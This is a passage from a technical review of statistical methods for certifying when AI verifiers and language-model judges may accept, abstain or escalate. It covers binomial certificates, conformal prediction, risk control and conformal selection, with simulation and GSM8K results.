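An average acceptance rate of 16 per cent is still low, and some of the targets were loose. The weakest model got about two thirds of its problems wrong, so a target of three quarters of its base error allowed an error rate of nearly 50 per cent. More labels help if the scores are good. In Balaji's simulations with a base error of 16 per cent, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 produced a certificate in most draws once there were about 200 problems, and accepted half the solutions once there were about 500. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough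 to accept half.

### Which bound to use

The binomial calculation requires each output to be either right or wrong. Tasks that give partial credit, such as finding all the names in a text, need a bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1. Kotte compared three such bounds. In the formulas, r̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the loss on the n accepted cases, and L = ln(2/δ).

- Hoeffding's bound is r̄ + √(L/2n). It ignores the variance and so allows for the worst case.
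- The empirical Bernstein bound is r̄ + √(2s²L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)). It is tighter when the losses vary little, but its last term is large for small n.
- The betting method starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the accepted cases one at a time. At each case with loss r, it multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where the stake κ is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier cases. If the true error is α or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The threshold passes if the wealth gets there. Kotte repeats this for 22 orderings of the cases and uses the lowest final wealth.

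Kotte ran fixed-sequence tests with δ = 0.10 on 716 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a data set, a score and a target between 5 and 20 per cent. He also tried looser targets on the 179 combinations of model, data set and score. The first column of figures in the table, calculated from the formulas, gives the number of accepted cases each method needs at α = 0.10 when all of them have zero loss.

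| Method | Error-free cases needed | Certified, targets up to 20% (of 716) | Certified, target 30% (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 22 | not compared | not compared |
| Betting | 49 | 80 | 41 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 | 35 |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 | 42 |

At the stricter targets, betting certified every configuration that Bernstein did, and Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did. Betting had its largest advantage when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data used for calibration, it certified 4.2 per cent of the configurations, against 1.9 per cent for Bernstein and 1.1 per cent for Hoeffding. At a 30 per cent target, Hoeffding certified more than Bernstein because the tasks that become certifiable there have high variance, and Bernstein's extra term then loosens the bound more than the rest of the formula tightens it.

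The choice of bound mattered less than these rankings suggest, since even the best bound certified only 11 per cent of the configurations. Most of the remaining configurations had base errors far above the target. Kotte's sequence also starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 cases. If that threshold accepts exactly 20, none of the three methods can pass at a target of 20 per cent or less, even with no errors, so the starting point may explain part of the difference between the methods.

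The exact binomial bound is the best choice for verdicts that are simply right or wrong. Balaji tested two alternatives in his 20-way split, with the target equal to the base error. The mean acceptance rate fell from 0.21 with the exact binomial bound to 0.16 with a refinement of Hoeffding's bound and 0.09 with a betting-based bound. Neither alternative did better than the exact bound for any of the 21 pairs.

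### Judges that escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound to language-model judges. Each judge reads two responses to the same request and predicts which one people prefer. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the human label, which is the majority choice where several people labelled the pair. The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, that the judge agrees with the human label on at least a share 1 − α of the comparisons it decides. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, who may prefer a wrong answer.

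The Simulated Annotators confidence score comes from having the judge imitate a panel of people. The prompt shows the judge a few comparisons along with one annotator's choices, and the judge then assigns a probability to each response in the new pair. The procedure repeats this for up to five annotators and averages each response's probabilities. The confidence is the higher of the two averages, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 on a set of chatbot comparisons, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the model's ordinary output probability. However, assigning the example choices at random gave 0.71, so most of the gain came from averaging over several prompts. On a set of summaries, random choices barely improved the AUROC, while real ones raised it from 0.73 to 0.76.

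To save money, the method arranges judges in a cascade. Each comparison goes first to Mistral 7B, a small model. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. The cascade abstains if GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold. Each judge's threshold is calibrated separately at δ/3, on the cases that the earlier judges escalated. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it is at most α if all three are. Because δ is split, each judge needs more cases for certification. At α = δ = 0.10, the minimum rises from 22 error-free cases to 33.

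Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on 1,000 random splits of each data set, with δ = 0.10 and 392 to 500 calibration cases. They compared it with GPT-4 alone at the most lenient threshold whose observed error met the target.

| Data | Target agreement | Cascade: share decided | Cascade: splits that met target | GPT-4 alone: share decided | GPT-4 alone: splits that met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
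| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Mixed tasks (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The cascade met its target in just over 90 per cent of the splits, as δ = 0.10 requires, while deciding about as many cases as GPT-4 alone. With several hundred labels and a reasonably good score, the margin needed for a certificate reduces the number of cases decided only slightly. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4 made only 17.5 per cent of the cascade's decisions. Average agreement between people on these comparisons was 82 per cent where the cascade abstained and 90 per cent where it decided, which suggests that it abstained on cases that were hard for people too.

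The simulated panel was poor value on the same data. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 query per comparison with five annotators, but only 0.66 times as much with one. With one annotator, it still decided 60.9 per cent of the cases, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with five.

Jung and colleagues also calibrated the cascade on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from others. It met the 85 per cent target in 91 per cent of the splits, though it decided fewer cases (55.4 per cent). None of those chatbots had adapted its responses to the judges.

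## Conformal prediction, risk control and selection

Binomial certificates allow a probability of at most δ that an unlucky calibration set makes the bound fail. Most conformal methods drop δ and bound an error rate averaged over both calibration sets and new cases. This takes fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee about the threshold an operator gets from a single calibration set. The methods also bound different errors, so an operator who wants to limit selective error can easily choose a method that limits something else.

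### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each new case. For a verifier, the labels are "right" and "wrong". It uses a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when the label y fits the case x badly. If the verifier gives a solution a score v between 0 and 1, a simple choice for s is 1 − v for the label "right" and v for the label "wrong".

The operator computes the nonconformity score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

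k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at most q. With n = 199 and α = 0.10, q is the 180th smallest score.

The set coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least 1 − α. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true label, which the operator cannot see. Assume there are no ties.
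2. Because the cases are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. This is the only line that uses exchangeability.
3. Sₙ₊₁ is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q is one of them.
4. The probability of a rank of k or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k.

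The coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the method is only slightly conservative. If k is larger than n, there are too few calibration cases and the operator must include both labels every time. At a 10 per cent error target, nine calibration cases are enough to avoid this, whereas a binomial certificate at δ = 0.10 needs at least 22 accepted cases without an error.

The difference arises because the probability in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* is taken over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. If 199 calibration cases are independent draws, the true coverage of the resulting threshold varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Nearly half of all operators would get a threshold with less than 90 per cent coverage.

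### From a set to a decision

A verifier can use prediction sets to decide when to abstain by acting only when the set has one label. It accepts on {right}, rejects on {wrong}, and escalates when the set has both labels or neither. If q is 0.7, the set includes "right" when v is at least 0.3 and "wrong" when v is at most 0.7. The verifier therefore accepts above 0.7, rejects below 0.3, and escalates in between. Sets can be empty only when q is below 0.5, which happens when the verifier is more accurate than the target requires.

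The coverage guarantee does not apply separately to the cases that the verifier decides. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses occur in the other sets. If the verifier escalates the 60 per cent of cases whose sets contain both labels, a 10 per cent miss rate overall can mean a 25 per cent error rate among the 40 per cent it decides.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found a much larger gap on real data. They tried to select molecules active against HIV from a library in which only 3 per cent were active, and they counted a prediction set containing only "active" as a discovery. About 80 per cent of the discoveries were false at 90 per cent coverage, and more than 35 per cent were false even at 99 per cent coverage. The coverage guarantee still held because most of the sets contained both labels.

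### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from missed labels to other losses. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i at threshold λ, where a larger λ is more cautious, and let B be the largest possible loss. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra B is the largest loss the new case could have, used because its actual loss is unknown. Besides exchangeability, the theorem requires that no case's loss rise as λ becomes more cautious (monotonicity) and that the most cautious setting keep every case's loss at or below α.

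To see why this works, suppose the operator knew all n + 1 losses and chose the smallest λ at which their average was at most α. That choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss is at most α. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with B, so it chooses the same threshold or a more cautious one. By monotonicity, the new case's loss is then the same or lower.

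When the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the threshold of split conformal prediction. The loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of a polyp's pixels missed by a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut. Angelopoulos and his co-authors calibrated such a program with a target of missing at most 10 per cent. With 1,000 calibration images, it missed 9.87 per cent on average over 1,000 random splits. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any valid procedure of this kind under the same assumptions.

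*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide whether to release a language model's answer, abstain or escalate. Its loss penalizes an answer only if the system acts on it and it is factually wrong. For a verifier, the corresponding loss is 1 when it accepts a wrong solution and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone because a stricter threshold can only remove acceptances. Its expected value is the joint error.

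With n = 199 and α = 0.02, if the verifier accepts W wrong solutions from the calibration set, the formula requires (W + 1)/200 ≤ 0.02, so W can be at most three. A joint error of 2 per cent allows a selective error of up to 8 per cent (0.02/0.25) if the threshold accepts a quarter of all cases, and up to 40 per cent if it accepts one in twenty.

An operator who wants 5 per cent selective error at an acceptance rate of one quarter could set α to 0.0125, which permits one wrong acceptance in calibration. But this stricter target lowers the acceptance rate, so the selective error may still exceed 5 per cent.

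Pang and colleagues also group calibration cases into batches to reduce the number of calls to the language model. Using G batches raises the allowance for the unknown loss from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(G + 1). With 20 batches the allowance is 4.8 per cent, so the procedure uses its most cautious setting for any target below that.

### Selective error and losses that are not monotone

Balaji points out that conformal risk control does not apply directly to selective error, because selective error is not monotone. If the highest-scoring solution is wrong and the next nine are right, accepting only the top one instead of all ten raises the selective error from 10 to 100 per cent.

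In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) rewrites selective error as an average loss. The loss is 1 for accepting a wrong solution, 0 for accepting a right one, and α for abstaining. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. The loss is not monotone in the threshold, because the loss on a right solution rises from 0 to α when a higher threshold makes the verifier stop accepting it.

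The proof for conformal risk control fails at its last step if the loss is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in 2022 that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. They proposed replacing each case's loss at a given threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This does not help with selective error, because each solution's loss is at least α once the verifier abstains on it, so the average of the replaced losses never falls below α. Including B in the average raises it above α, and the verifier abstains on everything.

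The 2026 paper replaces monotonicity with a condition on how much the threshold depends on any single case. The condition compares a threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases (the calibration cases and the new case) with one chosen after leaving out a single case. The procedure is β-stable if leaving a case out raises the loss on that case by at most β on average. By exchangeability, the new case is as likely as any other to be the one left out, so its expected loss is at most β higher than if the operator had chosen the threshold from all n + 1 cases. For conformal risk control with a monotone loss, β is zero.

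Angelopoulos applies this to the simplest rule, which takes the most lenient threshold whose observed selective error meets the target. That rule can miss the target in about half of all calibration draws, but its average error may still be close to the target. He proves that it is stable with

β = 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the score ranking that the threshold moves when one case is left out. K tends to be small when the scores rank solutions well, because the error among accepted cases then crosses the target once and moves away from it. If that error hovers around the target, removing a single case can move the threshold a long way. The operator has to estimate E[K] by resampling the calibration set, so the number used in practice is an approximation.

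The excess β applies to the rewritten loss, so converting it back to selective error requires dividing it by the acceptance rate. Angelopoulos's corollary omits this step. If α = 0.05, n = 500 and E[K] = 5, then β is about 0.019, and if the verifier accepts half of the cases, its selective error may be as high as 8.8 per cent.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original formula but let the operator choose only among m thresholds fixed in advance. They assume that the cases are independent draws and that the most cautious threshold has an expected loss of at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss then exceeds α by at most

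√(ln(2m)/2n) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, this excess is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 for 10,000. It grows with the number of thresholds, m, for the same reason that binomial certificates need the Bonferroni correction. Aldirawi et al. also construct distributions for which the formula overshoots by order √(log m / n), so a better proof could not remove the excess.

For selective error, this excess must also be divided by the acceptance rate. With 10,000 calibration cases, 100 thresholds and a quarter of the cases accepted, it comes to about 7 percentage points. A binomial certificate based on the 2,500 accepted cases could certify a 5 per cent target with a margin of less than 1.5 percentage points, even with δ = 0.10 split over the 100 thresholds. The finite-grid result is more useful for graded losses averaged over all cases.

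In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the most lenient threshold that meets the target on the calibration data, provided every stricter threshold also meets it. They tested this by filtering low-confidence claims out of medical answers, and the average share of false claims among those retained stayed at or below every target they tried. Their theorem assumes a form of stability and requires each case's loss to change smoothly with the threshold. It does not cover a verifier that accepts or abstains, because that decision changes the loss in a single jump.

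*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) returns to a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Its certificate limits selective error, guarantees a minimum acceptance rate, and gives a lower bound on utility, defined as the value of accepted cases minus a fixed penalty for each abstention. The minimum acceptance rate rules out meeting the error target by accepting almost nothing.

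The method uses one calibration sample to compute three bounds for every setting in a finite grid. To measure error, it counts an accepted case with loss L as L − α and an abstention as zero, so the average is at most zero exactly when selective error meets the target α. An empirical Bernstein bound limits that average from above, a Clopper–Pearson bound limits the acceptance rate from below, and a third bound limits utility from below. The method returns the setting with the highest guaranteed utility among those that pass. If none passes, it reports that the problem is infeasible.

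This requires independent draws split into three parts, for training, for fixing the grid and targets, and for certification. The benefit also depends on the data. The method certified a range of acceptance rates 22 percentage points wider than a Hoeffding-based method did on one image-labelling task, but the Hoeffding-based method did better on another.

### Conformal selection

Selective error is at most α when joint error is at most α times the acceptance rate. Conformal selection takes the acceptance rate from the new cases themselves, so it needs a batch of them. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, give each new case j the p-value

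pⱼ = (1 + number of wrong calibration cases that score at least as high as j) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that few wrong calibration cases score at least as high as the case being tested. Accepting every case with a p-value of at most α is the same as conformal risk control on joint error. With n = 199 and α = 0.02, a case is accepted only if at most three wrong calibration cases score at least as high.

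The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, adjusts this cut-off to the batch. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most αk/m, and accepts the k cases with the smallest p-values. The cut-off is therefore α times the share of the batch accepted. With a target α of 8 per cent and a quarter of the batch accepted, the cut-off is 0.02, which again allows three wrong acceptances in calibration. The operator now sets the 8 per cent target directly, and the procedure computes the cut-off.

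The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong cases among those accepted, counting a batch with no acceptances as zero. Jin and Candès prove that this rate is at most α if each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases given the rest of the batch. On the HIV data, a target of 10 per cent gave a false discovery rate of 9.6 per cent, but the procedure accepted only about 26 of roughly 8,000 molecules, and these included just 8 per cent of the active ones.

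A selection rule can also fix the cut-off in advance, as one in *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) does. The denominator of the p-value determines whether such a rule bounds joint error or the false acceptance rate. Jin and Candès describe a variant that divides by n₀ + 1, where n₀ is the number of wrong calibration cases. A wrong new case is exchangeable with those n₀ cases, so by the rank argument its p-value falls below a fixed cut-off t with probability at most t, which bounds the false acceptance rate.

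Conformal Alignment applies conformal selection to the outputs of large models. Gui and colleagues split a set of labelled outputs in two. They use one part to train a small model that predicts whether an output will meet a chosen standard, and the other to compute p-values. In their chest X-ray example, a report meets the standard if it agrees with a human expert's report. Doctors receive the selected reports, and human experts can deal with the rest.

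The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how correctness is judged. In the question-answering tests, an answer counted as correct if its word-overlap score against a reference answer was at least 0.3, so a false answer with similar wording could pass.

Small calibration sets can also force the procedure to accept either a large share of the batch or none of it. Balaji used the p-values that divide by n₀ + 1, which are never smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1). For the procedure to accept k cases, that minimum must be at most αk/m. It therefore accepts either nothing or at least m/(α(n₀ + 1)) cases. With 25 wrong calibration cases and a 10 per cent target, it accepts either none of the batch or at least 38.5 per cent of it.

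Whether the procedure accepts anything depends on the whole batch. It accepts at least one case if and only if, for some positive whole number i, the share of new cases with p-values of at most i/(n₀ + 1) is at least i/(α(n₀ + 1)). The simplest way to meet this condition is with i = 1, when at least 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the batch outscores every wrong calibration case.

Six of Balaji's seven provers had only 6 to 24 wrong calibration solutions. With the target set to the base error, the procedure accepted nothing in 74 per cent of random splits on average. It worked reliably only for the weakest prover, which had 108 wrong solutions. Balaji calls the need for wrong solutions perverse, because a more accurate prover produces fewer of them.

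Part of the problem comes from Balaji's choice of p-value. Under the version in Conformal Alignment, the minimum share of the batch is 1/(α(n + 1)), where n counts all the calibration cases. For Qwen3-8B, with 74 calibration problems and a target of about 9 per cent, Balaji's version could never accept anything, because the minimum exceeded the whole batch. Under the Conformal Alignment version, about 15 per cent of the batch would have to outscore every wrong calibration solution, which might still not happen because this model's score is weak.

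### A shortlist before a choice

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* combines split conformal prediction with binomial testing for judges that choose among several responses. With many candidates, a judge's highest confidence scores stop being a good guide to agreement with people. The paper measures this by comparing pairs of confidence thresholds and counting how often the stricter one had lower agreement. For the judge Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14 per cent of pairs when there were five candidates and 34 per cent when there were twenty. Random ordering would give about 50 per cent.

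In the first stage, the judge ranks the candidates. The operator records the rank of the human favourite in each of the n calibration cases and sets the shortlist length to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks. By the rank argument, the shortlist contains the favourite with probability at least 1 − α. In the second stage, the judge picks the top-scoring response on the shortlist if its score exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains or escalates. A fixed sequence of exact binomial tests sets that margin so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of picks are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist.

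The combined guarantee is that the judge agrees with people on at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of the cases it decides, or 81 per cent when ε and α are both 0.10. This also assumes that the favourite is not missing from the shortlist more often when the margin is large, because the shortlist's coverage is an average over all cases, including those on which the judge abstains. The researchers checked this assumption on data but did not prove it.

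Within the shortlist, stricter thresholds almost always had higher agreement. The two-stage method met its targets more often than a single-stage method and decided more cases. Better ordering helps mainly by keeping the sequence of tests from stopping early.

### Which error each method bounds

In the table, "average" means an average over both calibration draws and new cases. "High probability" means the bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration draws.

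| Method | Error it bounds | How the bound holds | Assumption about the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial certificate | Selective error | High probability | Independent draws |
| Split conformal prediction | Missed labels among all cases, including those escalated | Average | Exchangeable |
| Conformal risk control | Joint error | Average | Exchangeable |
| Stability bound | Selective error, plus an excess | Average | Exchangeable |
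| Finite-grid bound | Expected loss over all cases, plus an excess | Average | Independent draws |
| Joint certificate | Selective error, with a minimum acceptance rate | High probability | Independent draws |
| Conformal selection | False discovery rate in a batch | Average | Exchangeable |
| Shortlist, then choice | Disagreement with people among decided cases | Average for the shortlist, high probability for the choice | Independent draws, and no more misses at large margins |

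## What a valid guarantee says about the cases accepted

Suppose a verifier comes with a guarantee of "at most 10 per cent error". The methods so far differ in which error they bound, but they also differ in what the 10 per cent is an average over. It could mean at least four things:

- **Averaged over calibration draws (marginal).** The error averages at most 10 per cent over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected.
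- **For this calibration set (calibration-conditional).** The threshold that the operator actually has makes at most 10 per cent error on new cases.
- **For each subgroup.** The error is at most 10 per cent on geometry problems, at most 10 per cent on algebra problems, and so on.
- **For an issued certificate.** When the procedure certifies a threshold, that threshold seldom has an error above 10 per cent.

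Split conformal prediction gives only the marginal guarantee. A binomial certificate gives the calibration-conditional guarantee, except with probability δ. Neither gives a guarantee for subgroups or for issued certificates, although people who rely on accepted work may well assume there is one.

### One calibration set

If the calibration cases are independent draws and their scores have no ties, the set coverage of split conformal prediction for a fixed calibration set follows a known distribution:

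set coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is the rank of the score that serves as the threshold. To see why, replace each calibration score by the share of the population that scores no higher. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage is the k-th smallest of the n shares, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has this Beta distribution.

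With n = 999 and α = 0.10, the distribution of coverage is Beta(900, 100). Its mean is 90 per cent and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of calibration sets give a coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes about 1,000 calibration cases as enough for most purposes. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and the lower tail determines how often an operator gets a bad calibration set. Observed coverage varies further because the test set is also finite. On 100 new cases, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points even if the true coverage is exactly 90 per cent.

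*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes how to turn the marginal guarantee into a calibration-conditional one. The operator raises k, the threshold's rank among the calibration scores, until the Beta distribution of coverage puts at most probability δ below the target. With 999 calibration cases and δ = 0.10, the threshold becomes the 912th smallest score instead of the 900th.

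Exchangeability alone does not guarantee the target coverage for a given calibration set. Suppose an urn holds n + 1 cases and the operator draws n at random for calibration, leaving one to test. The draws are exchangeable, but the calibration set determines which case is left, so the coverage given that set is either 0 or 100 per cent.

### Subgroups and single inputs

In the running example, 25 of the 500 accepted solutions were wrong. If 50 of the accepted solutions were about geometry and all 25 errors were among them, the error rate would be 50 per cent for geometry and zero for everything else, but the overall rate of 5 per cent would still be correct. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a 5 per cent error rate that is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. He remarks that both groups could object to calling 5 per cent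 the probability of error.

Ideally the guarantee would hold for every input, but Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. For classification, suppose a method's sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input, under every distribution. Then at almost every input that has probability zero on its own, the set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With two labels and α = 0.10, the set therefore contains both "right" and "wrong" at least 80 per cent of the time. A verifier that escalates whenever the set contains both labels would decide at most a fifth of these inputs, however easy they were.

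To prove this, suppose the method often leaves out the label "right" near some input. Take a second distribution that is the same except in a tiny region around that input, where every solution is right. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method behaves as before and misses the true label there too often. The method has to guard against this possibility at every input.

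The theorem does not strictly cover written solutions, because each text has positive probability. But that probability is usually so small that the text never appears in the calibration set, so almost the same argument applies. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions similar impossibility results for the average label at a given input, which is the probability p in Chow's rule if right solutions are labeled 1 and wrong ones 0.

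Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker demand is achievable. They required the guarantee to hold for every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. There is a crude way to do this, which is to run an ordinary method with the target αγ in place of α. For any such group,

αγ ≥ Pr(error) ≥ Pr(error and in the group) ≥ γ · Pr(error | in the group),

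so the error within the group is at most α. To get 5 per cent error in every group that makes up a tenth of the population, the operator needs 0.5 per cent error overall. Barber and colleagues prove that, for predictions of a numerical quantity, no method that protects all such groups can give essentially shorter intervals than this crude one.

### What group-wise methods recover

The average guarantee can also hold within each group if the operator names the groups in advance. Vovk calibrates each group separately, comparing a new case only with calibration cases from the same group, so the rank argument works within each group. The groups can depend on the true label. For example, conformal selection bounds the false acceptance rate when it compares a new case only with calibration cases that are known to be wrong.

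Separate calibration needs enough labels in every category, and the categories cannot overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove the second restriction. They start from the fact that a prediction set C(X) has coverage 1 − α at every input exactly when

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every weighting function f, where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Requiring this only for constant f gives the marginal guarantee. Adding a function that is 1 on geometry problems and 0 elsewhere gives a guarantee for geometry. The method fits a threshold that varies with the input, using a regression that estimates quantiles, and its coverage in each group G lies between 1 − α and

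1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · Pr(G)).

With 999 calibration cases, ten groups and a 90 per cent target, a group with a fifth of the cases gets between 90 and 95 per cent coverage. For a group with a twentieth, the upper limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the method may include both labels for every case in that group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on inputs and labels together, such as wrong solutions to geometry problems. Its error bound is also inversely proportional to the group's share of the cases.

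These guarantees apply to set coverage. To limit selective error by group, an operator can certify a separate threshold for each group, but each group must then reach the certification floor on its own. This still doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to define, which an adaptive prover may find.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) study a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer so that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains. The guarantee held on average, but answers about subjects that were probably rare in the training data were correct much less often. Their alternative lets the stated probability vary between answers and calibrates it within groups. For one question about shingles vaccines, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63 per cent guarantee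 kept almost all of it.

### When a procedure seldom issues a certificate

Conditioning on an event can also weaken a guarantee when the event is the issuing of a certificate. A procedure fires when it certifies a threshold instead of abstaining on everything. Balaji proves that if a valid procedure fires with probability P, then

Pr( R(λ̂) > α | fires ) ≤ min(1, δ/P).

The proof is short. If the procedure does not fire, it accepts nothing, and its error counts as zero. It can therefore fail only when it fires, which gives

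Pr(fails | fires) · P = Pr(fails) ≤ δ,

and dividing by P gives the result.

If the probability P of issuing a certificate is at most δ, every certificate can be wrong and the guarantee still holds. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, accept everything in 5 per cent of draws and otherwise abstain. If the base error is above the target, all its certificates are wrong, but it fails in only 5 per cent of draws and so is valid at δ = 0.10.

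Real procedures use the data, so Balaji simulated how they behave. He drew the scores of wrong and right solutions from two overlapping normal distributions, so the true error at every threshold was known. For each setting he drew 20,000 calibration sets and applied the binomial certificate that splits δ = 0.10 over up to 20 thresholds. The table shows five of the eight settings.

| Base error | AUROC | Calibration cases | Target, as share of base error | Fires | Fails, all draws | Fails, when it fires |
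|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | Three quarters | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | Three quarters | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | Three quarters | 1.9% | 0.27% | 14.8% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | Half | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52.0% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | Half | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69.4% |

The procedure failed in at most 0.3 per cent of draws in every setting, far below the permitted 10 per cent, but 69 per cent of the certificates it issued in the last row were wrong. Most certificates come from safe thresholds when good scores make the target easy to reach. If the target is nearly out of reach, a calibration set needs unusual luck to pass, so a certificate is more likely to be wrong.

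For most of the wrong certificates, the true error was only slightly above the target. In the seven settings with enough failures to measure, the median true error of the wrong certificates was 4 to 12 per cent above the target, so with a target of 8 per cent, the true error would typically be below 9 per cent. In the eighth setting, the procedure issued only two certificates, and both had a true error more than 50 per cent above the target.

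The sequence of tests that starts at the certification floor issues certificates more often, which tightens the bound δ/P, but it also uses more of the permitted δ. In the first setting of the table, it issued a certificate in 85 per cent of draws, and about 6 per cent of those certificates were wrong, compared with 0.3 per cent for the 20-way split.

### Seven models on grade-school mathematics

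Balaji's experiments with real models show how often certificates are available in practice. He used seven models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions. For each model, he had 167 to 395 problems and used 30 per cent to train the scores, 40 per cent for calibration and 30 per cent for testing. He repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits.

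The main comparison was between word probabilities, the probe and the J-lens score. The J-lens score translated the model's internal activations into words and measured how those words changed from step to step. A person can inspect the features behind the word probabilities and the J-lens score, but not those behind the probe.

The table gives the percentage of splits in which the 20-way procedure fired. A target equal to the base error is a weak test, because accepting every case would meet it.

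| Model | Base error | Word probabilities, target at base error | Word probabilities, target at three quarters | Probe, target at base error | Probe, target at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64% | 58 | 5 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16% | 57 | 22 | 93 | 62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34% | 53 | 19 | 54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 12 | 1 | 29 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 19 | 2 | 31 | 6 |
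| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 25 | 5 | 39 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |

With the target error set at three quarters of the base error, the procedure fired in at most 10 per cent of splits for 15 of the 21 pairs of model and score. For those pairs, δ/P gives no protection. With the target fixed at 5 per cent, the average acceptance rate was below 0.1 per cent for every score.

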